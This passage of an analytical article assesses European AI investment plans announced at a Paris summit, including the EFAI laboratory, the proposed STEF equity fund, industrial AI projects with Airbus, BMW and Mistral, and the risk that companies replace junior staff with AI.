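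The Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), which could buy shares in companies and projects in AI, chips or satellite communications. In September, France and the Netherlands mentioned it only as a "possible future" fund, so it has advanced a little, but it has not invested anything. EFAI's €800 million will be private capital if the funders pay it, but a non-profit laboratory will spend it, not a company that wants to expand.

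The Paris summit added the most on customers. Airbus, BMW and Siemens all have work for an AI developer, and none has to wait for a change in public purchasing law. A private contract between BMW and Mistral would also give the United States little reason to retaliate. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Airbus was already a Mistral customer. A large multi-year order from BMW would be better evidence of a gain than a joint announcement.

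Seven governments and the Commission launched a laboratory less than three weeks after the Dublin meeting, though they had clearly prepared it earlier. The launch shows how quickly a few countries can act when they mostly contribute things they already have. The decisions Macron most wanted to speed up, on the EU budget and European preference, still need the other 20 member states.

### Macron's closing remarks and the objections

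Macron closed the summit by insisting that Europeans had "no other choice" than to speed up. He said, "we can win this race and we want to win this race." This was a bolder aim than in November, when he argued that a gigawatt would let Mistral stay in the competition. The projects he announced in between don't justify the bolder aim. They might help Europe win in AI for cars, aircraft and factories, where it has the customers and the data, but not in general models.

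Von der Leyen was more selective, saying the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should concentrate its investments "where the risks of dependency are the greatest". By that test, the Mistral and ASML computing project deserves priority over an AI model for aircraft design. Airbus would lose time if an American supplier cut off its design software, but a hospital that lost its cloud service could have serious problems within an hour.

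Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported on 3 December that Macron also warned companies against replacing their junior employees with AI, after a day of encouraging the same companies to use more of it. The two messages are compatible if companies use AI to help junior staff do more, but a manager with a budget to meet may replace them instead. An engineering company that replaced ten junior engineers with a €100,000 software contract would save money that year, but ten years later it would have no senior engineers who had learned the work. It would also be unable to hire them from competitors if every company had done the same.

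A warning probably won't be enough, because a company that keeps training juniors pays the whole cost and its competitors can then poach them. Governments could share the cost through apprenticeship subsidies, or require companies that receive public money for AI to offer some training places.

The sharpest criticism of the money appeared three days before the summit. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, argued that the EU meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private investors. He put the planned STEF at €50 billion and said that it depends on private money that Brussels can't command. (This €50 billion is separate from the €50 billion Macron wants for a gigawatt of computing capacity, though the two are easy to confuse.)

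Among the Paris results, EFAI's computing time should be fairly safe, because governments already control public supercomputers and only have to decide who uses them. Its €800 million is less certain, since a private funder could have a bad year before 2031. The four company projects depend entirely on private decisions. If AI shares keep falling, ASML or BMW could postpone one of them without breaking any announced contract.

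Macron's defenders can reply that companies want better crash simulations even without a subsidy. BMW will pay for one if it saves more than it costs, and a project that a company chooses to finance is more likely to be useful than one designed to win a grant. This is a fair answer for the aircraft and car projects, but it works less well for a large data centre or a chip design centre, where the company bears the cost and the rest of Europe gets much of the benefit. Gupta's test suggests that governments should also sign up as customers of those centres, as they plan to do at the gigafactories.
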